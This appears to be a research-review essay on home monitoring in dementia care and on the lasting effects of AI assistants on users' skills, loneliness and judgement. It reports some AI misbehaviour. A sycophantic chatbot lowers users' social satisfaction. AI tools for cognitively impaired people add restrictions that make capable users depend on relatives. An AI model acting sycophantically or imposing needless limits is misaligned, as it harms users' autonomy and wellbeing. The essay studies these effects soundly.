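The evidence for this explanation is weak, since only sixteen people moved because of safety concerns. If the technology made no difference to any of the ten categories, and the categories were independent, there would still be about a 40 per cent chance of at least one *p*-value below 0.05. More people with the full package also had serious incidents classed as safety concerns (13 against 5), but these may largely be the same people who moved.

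The way the researchers sorted the reasons raises another doubt. Most moves had several causes, and any mention of safety put a person in the safety category, even if wandering or a fall was also involved. Safety and wandering together account for 17 moves in each group. Families with more sensors may have described night-time walks as a safety problem rather than as wandering, in which case the technology changed how they explained the moves without changing the number of people who left home.

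Differences between the groups at the start don't explain the safety result very well. Staff had rated the safety risk at home as high for 19 people in the full-package group and 22 in the other, and the lower ratings were also evenly matched. According to *Differences in assistive technology installed for people with dementia living at home*, the ratings depended on past incidents, with few or none meaning a low risk and frequent or very serious ones meaning a high risk. The groups therefore started with similar numbers of known incidents, but sensors could still have revealed unknown ones.

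The poor matching of devices to needs could have made families worry either less or more. A door sensor that a person needed but never received can't have revealed any danger, while a badly placed sensor may frighten a family with false alarms. Nobody seems to have linked the 12 moves to particular devices, which would be the obvious next step.

If monitoring often exposed risks that led relatives to move people out of their homes, more people with the full package should have moved than people without it. Fewer did, which is the strongest evidence against a large effect of this kind. Monitoring may still lead to moves in some families while the same equipment helps others. A trial could test this by giving everyone the same sensors and randomly assigning relatives to see either all the data or only urgent alarms.

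Moving someone into a care home after a sensor's warning may be right. If a woman leaves the gas on every night, her family needs to know, though they could fit an automatic shut-off valve before considering that move. Relatives do harm when they mistake an old, tolerable risk for a new decline because they have only just learned of it.

### Two ratings of the same person

People with dementia and their carers each rated the quality of life of the person with dementia, on a scale where 1 means full health. The two groups' ratings led to different conclusions about the technology.

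| Average rating | By the person: full, basic | By the carer: full, basic |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.75, 0.77 | 0.54, 0.53 |
| After one year | 0.71, 0.79 | 0.48, 0.48 |
| After two years | 0.73, 0.82 | 0.46, 0.43 |

People with the full package were worse off, by their own ratings, after one year and after two. Over the two years they had 0.105 fewer quality-adjusted life years, equivalent to about 38 days in full health. The carers' ratings did not differ between the groups.

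Howard and colleagues mention that people in the trial sometimes found the technology disruptive. It may have made their lives worse in ways their carers didn't notice. For example, a woman might resent hearing a voice from a box in the hall, while her son notices only that the box works.

But the full-package group's own ratings were already 0.03 lower before the technology arrived. If that gap had stayed the same for two years, it would account for up to half of the 38 days. When Gathercole and colleagues compared how much the ratings had changed since the start, they found no significant difference between the groups. After two years, ratings were also missing for about a fifth of the people still expected to answer in the full-package group and a third in the basic group. If the least happy people in the basic group stopped answering, that alone would have raised the group's average.

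The score depended more on who gave it than on the technology. People with dementia rated their own lives more than 0.2 points higher than their carers rated them, nearly three times the 0.074 points that the researchers counted as a meaningful difference. Some people with dementia may have overlooked their own difficulties, and some tired, worried carers may have assumed that life with dementia must be miserable. A council that asks only carers whether monitoring works could miss both that the older person feels a loss and that she was fairly content without monitoring.

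### Inside nine homes

Matthew Lariviere, one of the ATTILA researchers, spent 208 hours with nine of the households that had the full package, usually visiting once a month for up to six months. He asked people about what they were doing at that moment, so they didn't have to rely on memory (Lariviere, Poland and colleagues, 2021, *Placing assistive technology and telecare in everyday practices of people with dementia*). The names below are pseudonyms.

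Violet Draper wore a fall detector round her neck. When she fell, it didn't go off, and she didn't press the button because she "did not want to be a bother". Her son got her a wrist version and reminded her every day to press it. Some months later she fell again and broke her leg. The new detector didn't go off either, but this time she pressed the button. The system worked because her son had kept coaching her, and a list of installed devices would not show that.

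Sam Brown had a recorder by the front door that played his daughter's voice, reminding him to lock up. It went off whenever anyone in the family put their shoes on, so he silenced it but left it in place. Seeing it was enough to remind him. He was able to find this smaller prompt because he could reach the switch.

Other families changed how they gave care. Arthur Clyde's son used to visit at weekends to check that his father had heated up and eaten his meals. After Arthur got a fall detector, his son often phoned instead, because he trusted the call centre to tell him about a fall. Arthur lost some company as a result. Phoning was also a less reliable way to check on his meals, because the detector doesn't monitor eating and a man with dementia may say he has eaten when he hasn't.

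It is hard to tell whether many relatives cut back like this. Gathercole and colleagues estimated that three months of unpaid care was worth £625 less in the full-package group at the start, £2,151 less after one year and £364 less after two. Only the one-year difference was significant. There is no clear sign of a lasting withdrawal, but a change from a Saturday visit to a phone call would not show up in these figures.

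Several carers told Lariviere that the technology gave them peace of mind. Lauren Smith, who lived in another county, had motion sensors in her father's living room, and the app on her tablet showed him getting up often. Lariviere rarely saw him leave his chair. One day he and Lariviere watched the dog jump on the couch, level with the sensors, and then saw activity appear in the app, so the movement that had reassured Lauren was probably the dog's. In the trial as a whole, carers' anxiety, depression and sense of burden did not differ between the groups over the first 24 weeks.

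### A tracker can widen or narrow a person's freedom

The argument that monitoring protects independence is stronger for location trackers than for most other devices, because the alternative may be to lock the person indoors. If a man's family can find him when he gets lost, they may let him go out alone for longer.

Claire Anansi had this in mind when her father William, who had moderate dementia, received a GPS tracker from his council. During one of Lariviere's visits, William left his flat without telling Claire. The call centre located him at a nearby market where he liked to eat Caribbean food. Claire phoned to tell him to come home, and asked the operator to repeat the message through the tracker's speaker. After ten minutes he answered and said he had had lunch. She told him again to come home, and the tracker then appeared to show him on a bus back to his flat.

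William was at a place he knew, doing something he enjoyed, and he found his way home. Claire could have used the tracker to see all this and leave him to his lunch, but she used it to call him back. She had reason to worry, because her father has dementia and had gone out without telling her. But his executional autonomy was intact that day, and she overrode his decision.

The same tracker can help a person go out alone or help his family restrict his movements, depending on what they have agreed to do with the information. They might agree to act only if he leaves an area he knows, stays out after dark or asks for help. Counting successful rescues won't show which way a tracker is being used, so researchers would also need to record how often people go out, how far they go and how often somebody calls them back.

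ATTILA recorded 36 serious incidents of wandering with the full package and 71 with the basic one. This is weak evidence for trackers, because some people had several incidents and the numbers of people involved were 25 and 36, a difference that chance could explain. By 24 weeks the full-package group had received only 28 devices for locating people and 37 that alerted someone to movement, so trackers alone can hardly explain the gap in incidents.

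### Who consents and who watches

People who dislike monitoring are unlikely to join a trial of it. Of the 298 people who declined to join ATTILA, 83 declined because they didn't want the technology, and 53 because they wanted it and might not have received the full package. The quality-of-life ratings come only from people who were willing to have the devices, or whose relatives agreed on their behalf.

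Relatives and older people often disagree about monitoring. Lariviere and colleagues describe an interview study in which people with dementia disliked what they saw as unnecessary surveillance, while their carers argued that reducing risk justified the intrusion. In another study, people with dementia rarely decided whether or how to install timers on their own ovens, and some misunderstood the alarms. Langmann's review also found relatives pressing older people to accept technology.

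A person who can't win such an argument in words may still resist physically. Lillian Campbell, who had severe dementia, tore out the cable of the sensor under her mattress. Her son Kenneth, who lived upstairs, then bought security cameras and watched her rooms downstairs on monitors in his living room. Lariviere saw how this helped Kenneth keep an eye on her. But although Lillian had found a way to refuse the sensor, she could not refuse a camera she might not notice or understand.

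Lillian may have objected to being monitored, or she may have felt a lump in the bed. Either way, a family could treat what she did as a reason to stop and look for something less intrusive. The case for going on without her agreement is stronger when the danger is more serious. A camera in a bathroom would need a far better reason than a smoke detector in a kitchen.

The older person also needs to know who sees what. A fall alarm may go to an operator, an activity chart to a daughter, and video to a son or a company's server. The older person might accept the alarm but refuse the chart and the video. Home helps and visiting friends who appear in the video also have an interest in who sees it.

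These questions become harder in a care home, where staff set the rules and residents share rooms. ATTILA stopped collecting data on participants once they moved into a care home, so it can't show what monitoring does there. With a bed sensor, staff might not need to open a resident's door every hour to check on her. But the sensor might also alert them each time she gets up, and they might send her back to bed when she would rather sit by the window. Hoek and colleagues observed that staff who are short of time already take over many of residents' choices in the morning. An alarm gives staff a chance to do the same at night.

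A relative who hides a camera in a resident's room may discover neglect that nobody would otherwise have believed, but the camera also films the resident undressed and the staff at work. Hiding a camera is easiest to justify when there is a specific suspicion and the filming lasts for a limited time, and hardest to justify when a family wants to watch from habit.

### Cameras and sensors that use AI

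Steventon and colleagues describe older telecare systems that not only report single events but also alert carers when somebody's behaviour departs from its usual pattern. AI extends this to more kinds of behaviour. The prompting systems AUTONOMOUS and CrossSense and the companion robot ElliQ already observe much of what their users do. They use this information mainly to help the user directly, but a relative might well ask to see it.

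A system that better interprets sensor data could reduce some of the problems in Lariviere's nine homes. A camera system can distinguish a man from a dog, and software could send a short message that he has fallen instead of a picture of him on the floor. This would protect his privacy better than Kenneth's monitors protected Lillian's. But even without showing anyone a picture, software can still report that he got up five times in the night or that a woman stayed until morning.

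Changes in routine are also ambiguous. A man who stays in bed until ten may be ill, or he may have stayed up to watch the football. If his daughter phones every time the software reports a change, he may go back to his old routine to avoid the calls, and so live by whatever habits the system learned in its first few weeks.

Even accurate software can make a person seem less safe than he is. In an invented example, a man falls on 10 days out of 1,000. A camera recognises 95 per cent of his falls, and on 2 per cent of the other days it mistakes something else for a fall:

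| Over 1,000 days | Number of days | Days with an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| He falls | 10 | 9.5 |
| He doesn't fall | 990 | 19.8 |

Two out of three alarms are false. A daughter who lives far away and can't check them will think her father falls about three times as often as he does, and she may start looking at care homes. To avoid this, somebody has to check each alarm and record whether it was real. For a man who falls every week, most of the alarms would be real.

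ATTILA can't show whether newer systems do better, because its participants joined between 2013 and 2016 and most of their devices were simple. But two of its findings are reasons to test the newer systems before councils buy them in large numbers. Devices that seemed obviously useful did not keep people at home significantly longer. People with the full package also rated their own quality of life lower than people with the basic package did, though carers' ratings showed no such gap.

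### Agreeing on monitoring before dementia advances

A person in the early stages of dementia can usually still say what she would accept later. Under the Mental Capacity Act, which applies in England and Wales, anyone making a decision for her must consider her wishes, including any relevant statement she wrote while she could still decide, and whether a less restrictive option would achieve the same purpose. She can also appoint somebody in advance to make decisions about her care when she no longer can.

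A general statement that she is "happy to have technology" would be little help to her daughter, who may have to choose between a door sensor and a camera. It would be more useful to go through separate questions while both can take part:

| Device | What she could settle in advance |
|---|---|
| Fall alarm | Who comes first, a neighbour, her daughter or an ambulance |
| Location tracker | Who may look, and when they may ask her to come home |
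| Motion or door sensors | Whether her family sees every movement or only an alarm |
| Camera | Which rooms it may never film, and who may watch or keep the pictures |

She could also say which risks she is willing to take. Someone who has walked to the same market for forty years may prefer a small chance of getting lost to staying indoors. If she said so, her daughter could weigh that preference against her own fear, and against a professional who asks why nobody stopped her mother.

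A plan like this has limits. At 72 she may refuse any camera because she can't imagine needing one, or accept everything to spare her children trouble. She may also change. If she agreed to a tracker but now takes it off every morning, that refusal still matters despite her earlier consent. Lariviere faced a similar problem and asked for consent again at each monthly visit, while families and councils often decide once, on the day of installation.

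PIRU, a health policy research unit in London, recommends careful, continuing assessment that starts from the person's needs rather than the technology and includes carers. A review every few months would be a good time to ask whether she still wants each device. Her family could also try turning the camera off for a week while keeping the alarm button on. If nothing goes wrong and she seems more at ease, they can leave it off.

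## Whether the same effects appear in general AI assistants

People of all ages use general AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and most of these users are not losing abilities to illness. The lasting effect of help is therefore easier to measure than in dementia care. Researchers can give an assistant to a random half of a group, later take it away, and test everyone unaided. Several teams have done this, with mixed results.

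### Mathematics practice with answers or with hints

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known of these experiments, which involved nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the students spent four 90-minute sessions on mathematics topics from their normal course. One group practised with textbooks and notes, another with an ordinary chatbot built on GPT-4, and a third with a tutor version that included input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. Everyone then took a test without AI.

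KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* gives the results relative to the textbook group:

| Group | Practice problems solved | Later test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% more | 17% worse |
| Tutor that gave hints | 127% more | About the same |

The tutor avoided most of the harm, but students didn't learn more with it than with a textbook, even though they solved more than twice as many practice problems. The experiment can't show that the hints alone caused the difference between the chatbots, because only the tutor had the teachers' input.

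### Giving up sooner

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three shorter experiments with people in the United States. In each, about half the participants worked on a set of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, where they could type "answer?" and get the solution. The sidebar then disappeared, and everyone did three more problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and Liu and colleagues treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

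| Last three problems, without AI | Solved: AI group, comparison group | Effect size | Skipped: AI group, comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment (305 people) | 57%, 74% | −0.45 | 20%, 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment (585 people) | 71%, 77% | −0.20 | 10%, 7% |
| Reading comprehension (168 people) | 76%, 89% | −0.42 | 8%, 1% |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one for skipping in the second experiment. The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could pass this check by copying its answers. The exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people in the comparison group and only six of the 191 in the AI group, so more weak solvers stayed in the AI group. The second experiment tested people before they had any AI, and the effect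 size fell by more than half.

Each experiment took about 15 minutes, and the test came immediately after the help. Participants earned the same amount regardless of how many problems they solved. Someone who had just been given eleven answers may have seen no reason to work out three more by hand, even if they hadn't lost any ability.

Lack of practice could explain the whole effect, since the comparison group had been solving problems while many AI users copied answers. Lack of practice can't explain the harm that Avorn and Langer found with jigsaw puzzles. To test whether AI help does harm beyond the lost practice, researchers would need a third group that spends the session on something unrelated.

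In the second fractions experiment, 61 per cent of the people with access to AI said they had mainly asked it for answers. They later solved 65 per cent of the problems on their own, while those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76 per cent. This fits the Turkish result, but it is only a correlation, because people chose how to use the AI. Those who said they hadn't used it solved 89 per cent, compared with 77 per cent in the group without access. These non-users were probably more careful or more motivated from the start, although the groups' scores on the first test had been similar.

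### Experiments that found no loss

In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), 111 people played a board game with AI help and 100 played without it. The players with help finished with an average of 27.3 of the 64 discs, compared with 21.5 for the others. When both groups later played without help, there was no detectable difference between them. The AI group held 0.25 more discs, with a confidence interval from 0.58 fewer to 1.09 more.

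In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) gave 1,174 adults in Argentina a business problem to diagnose in an email to their boss. AI raised the scores of less educated participants by 1.24 standard deviations and those of more educated participants by 0.83. Everyone then answered questions about the same problem without AI. People who had used AI did no worse than those who hadn't, and the less educated ones scored slightly higher, by 0.17 standard deviations. But the questions were about the cause of the problem and details of the task, so people may have remembered what the AI had told them, and a new problem would be a stricter test of skill.

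Among the participants with AI, those who relied on it heavily did much better on the later questions only if they also put in effort. This too is a correlation, because participants were not assigned to put in more or less effort.

The logic-puzzle study *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) has a similar limit. People who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't, but this may be because people who find puzzles hard ask for more help.

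These experiments consistently show that good results with AI are a poor guide to what someone can do without it. In the board game, players who did better with AI tended to do worse on their own (a correlation of −0.31). In the logic puzzles, people's scores with AI overstated how well they later did alone. Users may not notice this themselves. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Turkish students with the ordinary chatbot did not realise it had set them back. A relative who watches someone manage well with a prompting device can likewise overestimate what that person could do without it.

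### Doctors who search for adenomas

A colonoscopy is a camera examination of the bowel, done partly to find adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen, then used it on some days and not on others.

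The researchers looked only at colonoscopies done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months before AI was introduced and in 22.4 per cent in the three months after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The link between AI's introduction and lower detection remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

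These doctors were already well practised before the AI arrived, so the study is more relevant than the school experiment to the fear that help wears skills down. But it had no comparison group of doctors who never got AI. According to The ASCO Post's *Routine AI assistance may lead to loss of skills in endoscopists*, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients with the AI switched on, which is still below the 28.4 per cent they had found alone a few months earlier. Either their own searching had worsened so much that the AI couldn't make up for it, or something else had also changed, such as the mix of patients.

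A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
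| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

In an analysis that allowed for differences between individual doctors, neither group showed a significant change from before they had AI. The odds ratio was 1.03 for the inexperienced doctors (confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34) and 0.93 for the experienced ones (0.76 to 1.12). But the AI hadn't helped the experienced doctors, so they may never have come to rely on it.

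Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may fade once doctors stop using AI. The two teams also counted different things. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed, so the doctors may have missed mainly small growths that the Norwegian trial would not have counted.

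AI might even help beginners. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies. The study compared only six doctors and did not assign them randomly.

### Missing a gain or losing a skill

Someone who practises with AI may fail to acquire a skill, which is different from losing one. The formula for the lasting effect gives the same result in both cases, as these invented scores out of 10 show:

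| | With AI or a device | Comparison group | Lasting effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students learning fractions | 3 → 5 | 3 → 6 | −1 |
| Experienced doctors | 9 → 8 | 9 → 9 | −1 |
| People with dementia | 6 → 4 | 6 → 5 | −1 |

The students learned something, but less than their classmates, and they can catch up. The doctors lost some skill but could probably recover it with practice. The people with dementia would have declined anyway, and they may never regain the additional ability they lost. A result from a school can therefore suggest what to look for in eldercare, but not how serious the effect would be.

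Some skills are also not worth keeping. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS, and would count this as a loss of power only if the person needed the skill to understand the world, judge it by their own values or act on those values. An accountant can forget long division without much harm, but a child who never learns fractions will struggle with algebra, and a doctor who stops noticing adenomas puts patients at risk whenever the AI is off.

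The effect also depends on which part of an activity the AI takes over. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes research in which training with chess computers raised players' ratings by about 11 points a year. The computer replaced the human opponent, so players still had to find their own moves.

### Loneliness and emotional dependence

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment by OpenAI and MIT on whether chatbots affect people's social lives. The researchers asked 981 people, with an average age of 40, to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

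On average, people were slightly less lonely at the end of the study than at the start, but they also socialised slightly less. Because everyone had a chatbot, Fang and colleagues could not tell whether it caused either change. They mention holidays and the season as other possible causes.

People who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable at the end of the study, even after adjusting for their starting levels. This is the study's most alarming result, but it is only a correlation. Someone whose relationship breaks down in the second week, for example, may as a result become lonelier and talk to a chatbot more.

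The random assignment gives better evidence about voice and topic, but the effects were small. Voice users were a little less lonely and less dependent than text users who spent the same amount of time chatting. This comparison is flawed because the voices led people to chat for longer, about six minutes a day with the expressive voice and four with text. At six minutes a day, it therefore matches ordinary voice users with text users who were keener than most. Personal topics slightly increased loneliness but reduced dependence, so a design can improve one outcome and worsen the other.

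Fang and colleagues found that older participants tended to end the study with higher emotional dependence. Because the analysis was exploratory, this finding needs a separate test, ideally with people as old as ElliQ's users.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 1,364 Americans spent three weeks either without an AI or discussing personal matters every other day with one that agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them. The main results compare the agreeable AI with the neutral one. People with the agreeable AI became nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as their friends and family. They also rated their social lives as less satisfying, at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral AI.

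However, they did not spend less time with other people or feel less understood by them. The harm seems to have been that friends compared less well with a machine that always took their side. In a separate test, 500 people tried all three versions, and 55 per cent chose to continue with the agreeable one. A company that relies on what users like best could easily end up selling the harmful version.

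Both studies took their main measurements when the period of chatbot use ended, so they can't show whether anyone missed the chatbot afterwards. Some people with companion robots said they would miss their robots.

### Handing over judgement

People also ask AI assistants what to think and do. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites a study in which people talked to an AI for 20 minutes and later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. People can follow advice without losing autonomy if they weigh it first, so the harder question is how often they stop weighing it.

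Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect privacy, the researchers had AI models rate each conversation for three risks: that the user would come to believe something false, hand over moral judgements, or hand over actions that should express the user's own values.

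The most common severe risk was potential for false belief, which occurred in about one in 1,300 conversations. Moderate or severe risks of any kind occurred in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with below 1 per cent of those about software.

In one group of conversations, users repeatedly asked for romantic messages, and Claude supplied the wording and emojis and told them how many hours to wait before sending. Some users later regretted messages they had sent, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found signs that a user had acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent of conversations, or about one in 5,500. They found no clear case of a user adopting a moral judgement that wasn't their own.

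These are rough figures. Most people who regret a message probably don't go back and tell the chatbot, so the true number may be higher. But because these events are so rare, a few wrong ratings per ten thousand conversations would change the result a lot. The study is also observational, so it can't show that these users would have judged better without Claude.

Users gave the risky conversations more approval than average. PARO has a similar problem, because it repeats whatever makes people stroke it. A company may learn little from approval in the moment about whether people will later be glad of what they did.

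### Assistants that act for the user

OpenAI's Dots send email and buy things for their users. This is mainly executional help, like fastening the buttons of a woman who has chosen her own clothes, and it can leave the decisions to the user. A man who tells his assistant to reorder the same coffee has already decided what he wants. But if he asks it to buy his sister a birthday present for about £30, he leaves most of the decision to the assistant. It has to pick the present, the shop and perhaps the words on the card, and he may not know what it chose until she has received the present.

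Sharma and colleagues imagine someone who wants to protect a forest but has no time, so he asks an AI to write a public comment against a building project. If the draft misstates his view, he has a chance to notice when he sends it. An assistant that also sends the comment removes that chance. A proactive assistant, which starts tasks itself, may determine whether he comments at all.

So far, no trial seems to have measured how months of using such an assistant affect people's choices. Researchers could regularly show users the options the assistant chose from when it bought something, and ask which they would have picked. They could also check whether users still know what they are paying for and can place an order themselves.

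The obvious safeguard is for the assistant to ask before it acts. If *p* is the chance that it has misunderstood the user, *H* is the harm of a wrong action and *c* is the bother of a question, asking is worthwhile when *p* × *H* > *c*. Suppose the bother of a question is 1 unit and the harm of a wrong coffee order is 5. The assistant should then ask when *p* is above 20 per cent. If the action is instead an email to an estranged brother, and the harm of getting it wrong is 500, it should ask when *p* is above 0.2 per cent.

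This sum counts only mistakes, so an assistant that could predict the man's choice of present almost perfectly would have no reason to ask him. Yet he may want to choose it himself because it is for his sister. The designer would have to count the loss of that choice as a harm too, and only the man can say how large that harm is.

### When the assistant asks a relative

An assistant for someone with dementia may ask a relative instead of the user. In *Balancing Safety and Autonomy* (2026), Meng, Chen and colleagues studied how 45 people with cognitive impairment used generative AI, including medical chatbots, memory-training tools and conversational companions. They interviewed 31 of them directly. Seven doctors and seven relatives described how the other 14 used it.

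A 60-year-old man with mild impairment couldn't change the time of a reminder until the system had recognised a second person's face, because the change needed his family's confirmation. Another man said that the AI told him to consult his family about things he could decide himself. "I am an adult, and I should have my own dignity," he said. A 66-year-old woman complained that tasks she could once do alone now took many steps and other people's help.

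These features were there for safety. Doctors liked having a responsible person check the AI's suggestions before anyone acted on them, and a wrong change to a medicine reminder could be dangerous. But in these cases the features created a dependence that the impairment hadn't. The man now needed a relative to operate the reminder, even though he could do it himself.

Almost all the people with mild impairment described conflicts of this kind, but such conflicts hardly appeared in the accounts of people with severe impairment. The restrictions still may not have suited people with severe impairment, because others usually spoke for them, and someone who can no longer object may seem content. One man with moderate impairment did say that limited information was now "just right for me", though it would once have made him angry.

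The study relied on interviews, so it can't measure how many mistakes the checks prevented. But it shows that one setting for everyone with a diagnosis will restrict some people who don't need restricting.

### Design features tested against alternatives

Of the alternatives to giving answers, hints have the strongest evidence, mainly from the Turkish experiment. But Maier and colleagues cite research in which withholding answers discouraged weaker learners and made them more reliant on the system, and other research in which users found ways round the restriction. Some of the people Meng and colleagues interviewed liked being asked to remember for themselves. One man found his medicine after the AI asked whether he had opened a certain drawer the day before. The man with the locked reminder, however, said he sometimes stopped using the AI because it kept asking questions when he was tired.

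Maier and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by leaving the answers available. In their experiment with 704 people, an assistant for fraction problems offered guidance first and gave the full answer only if the person asked. Between problems, some participants saw feedback on how much help they had requested and what this might mean for their learning. Others earned 10 points for a correct answer if they had used no help or only general guidance, but 1 point if they had asked for the full answer.

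The feedback reduced requests for full answers (odds ratio 0.47) and improved results on a later test without AI (odds ratio 1.51). If people would otherwise have asked for the full answer 40 per cent of the time, the feedback would reduce this to about 24 per cent. If they would otherwise have got 60 per cent of the test right, it would raise this to about 69 per cent. The points had no detectable effect on either outcome.

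This is encouraging because the feedback took nothing away from the user. But it worked for people practising a skill in a single online session, and someone who just wants her tax form finished may ignore it. A person with dementia could be upset by regular reminders of how much help she has needed, and she may forget them by the next task.

The way an AI explains its advice may also matter. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites an experiment in which people chose exercises for others with an AI's help. People made better decisions without the AI after seeing contrastive explanations, which compare the AI's choice with another option, than after seeing explanations of its choice alone. The test came immediately afterwards, so it is unclear how long the benefit lasted.

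These experiments all compared fixed kinds of help. None reduced the assistant's help as the user improved, as some rehabilitation robots do. There also seems to be no controlled experiment comparing assistants that ask before acting with those that don't, or help levels set by users with levels set by someone else. Everyone who used AI in Maier and colleagues' experiment could choose between guidance and a full answer. Feedback changed how they used that choice, but the experiment didn't test whether having the choice was better than getting only hints.
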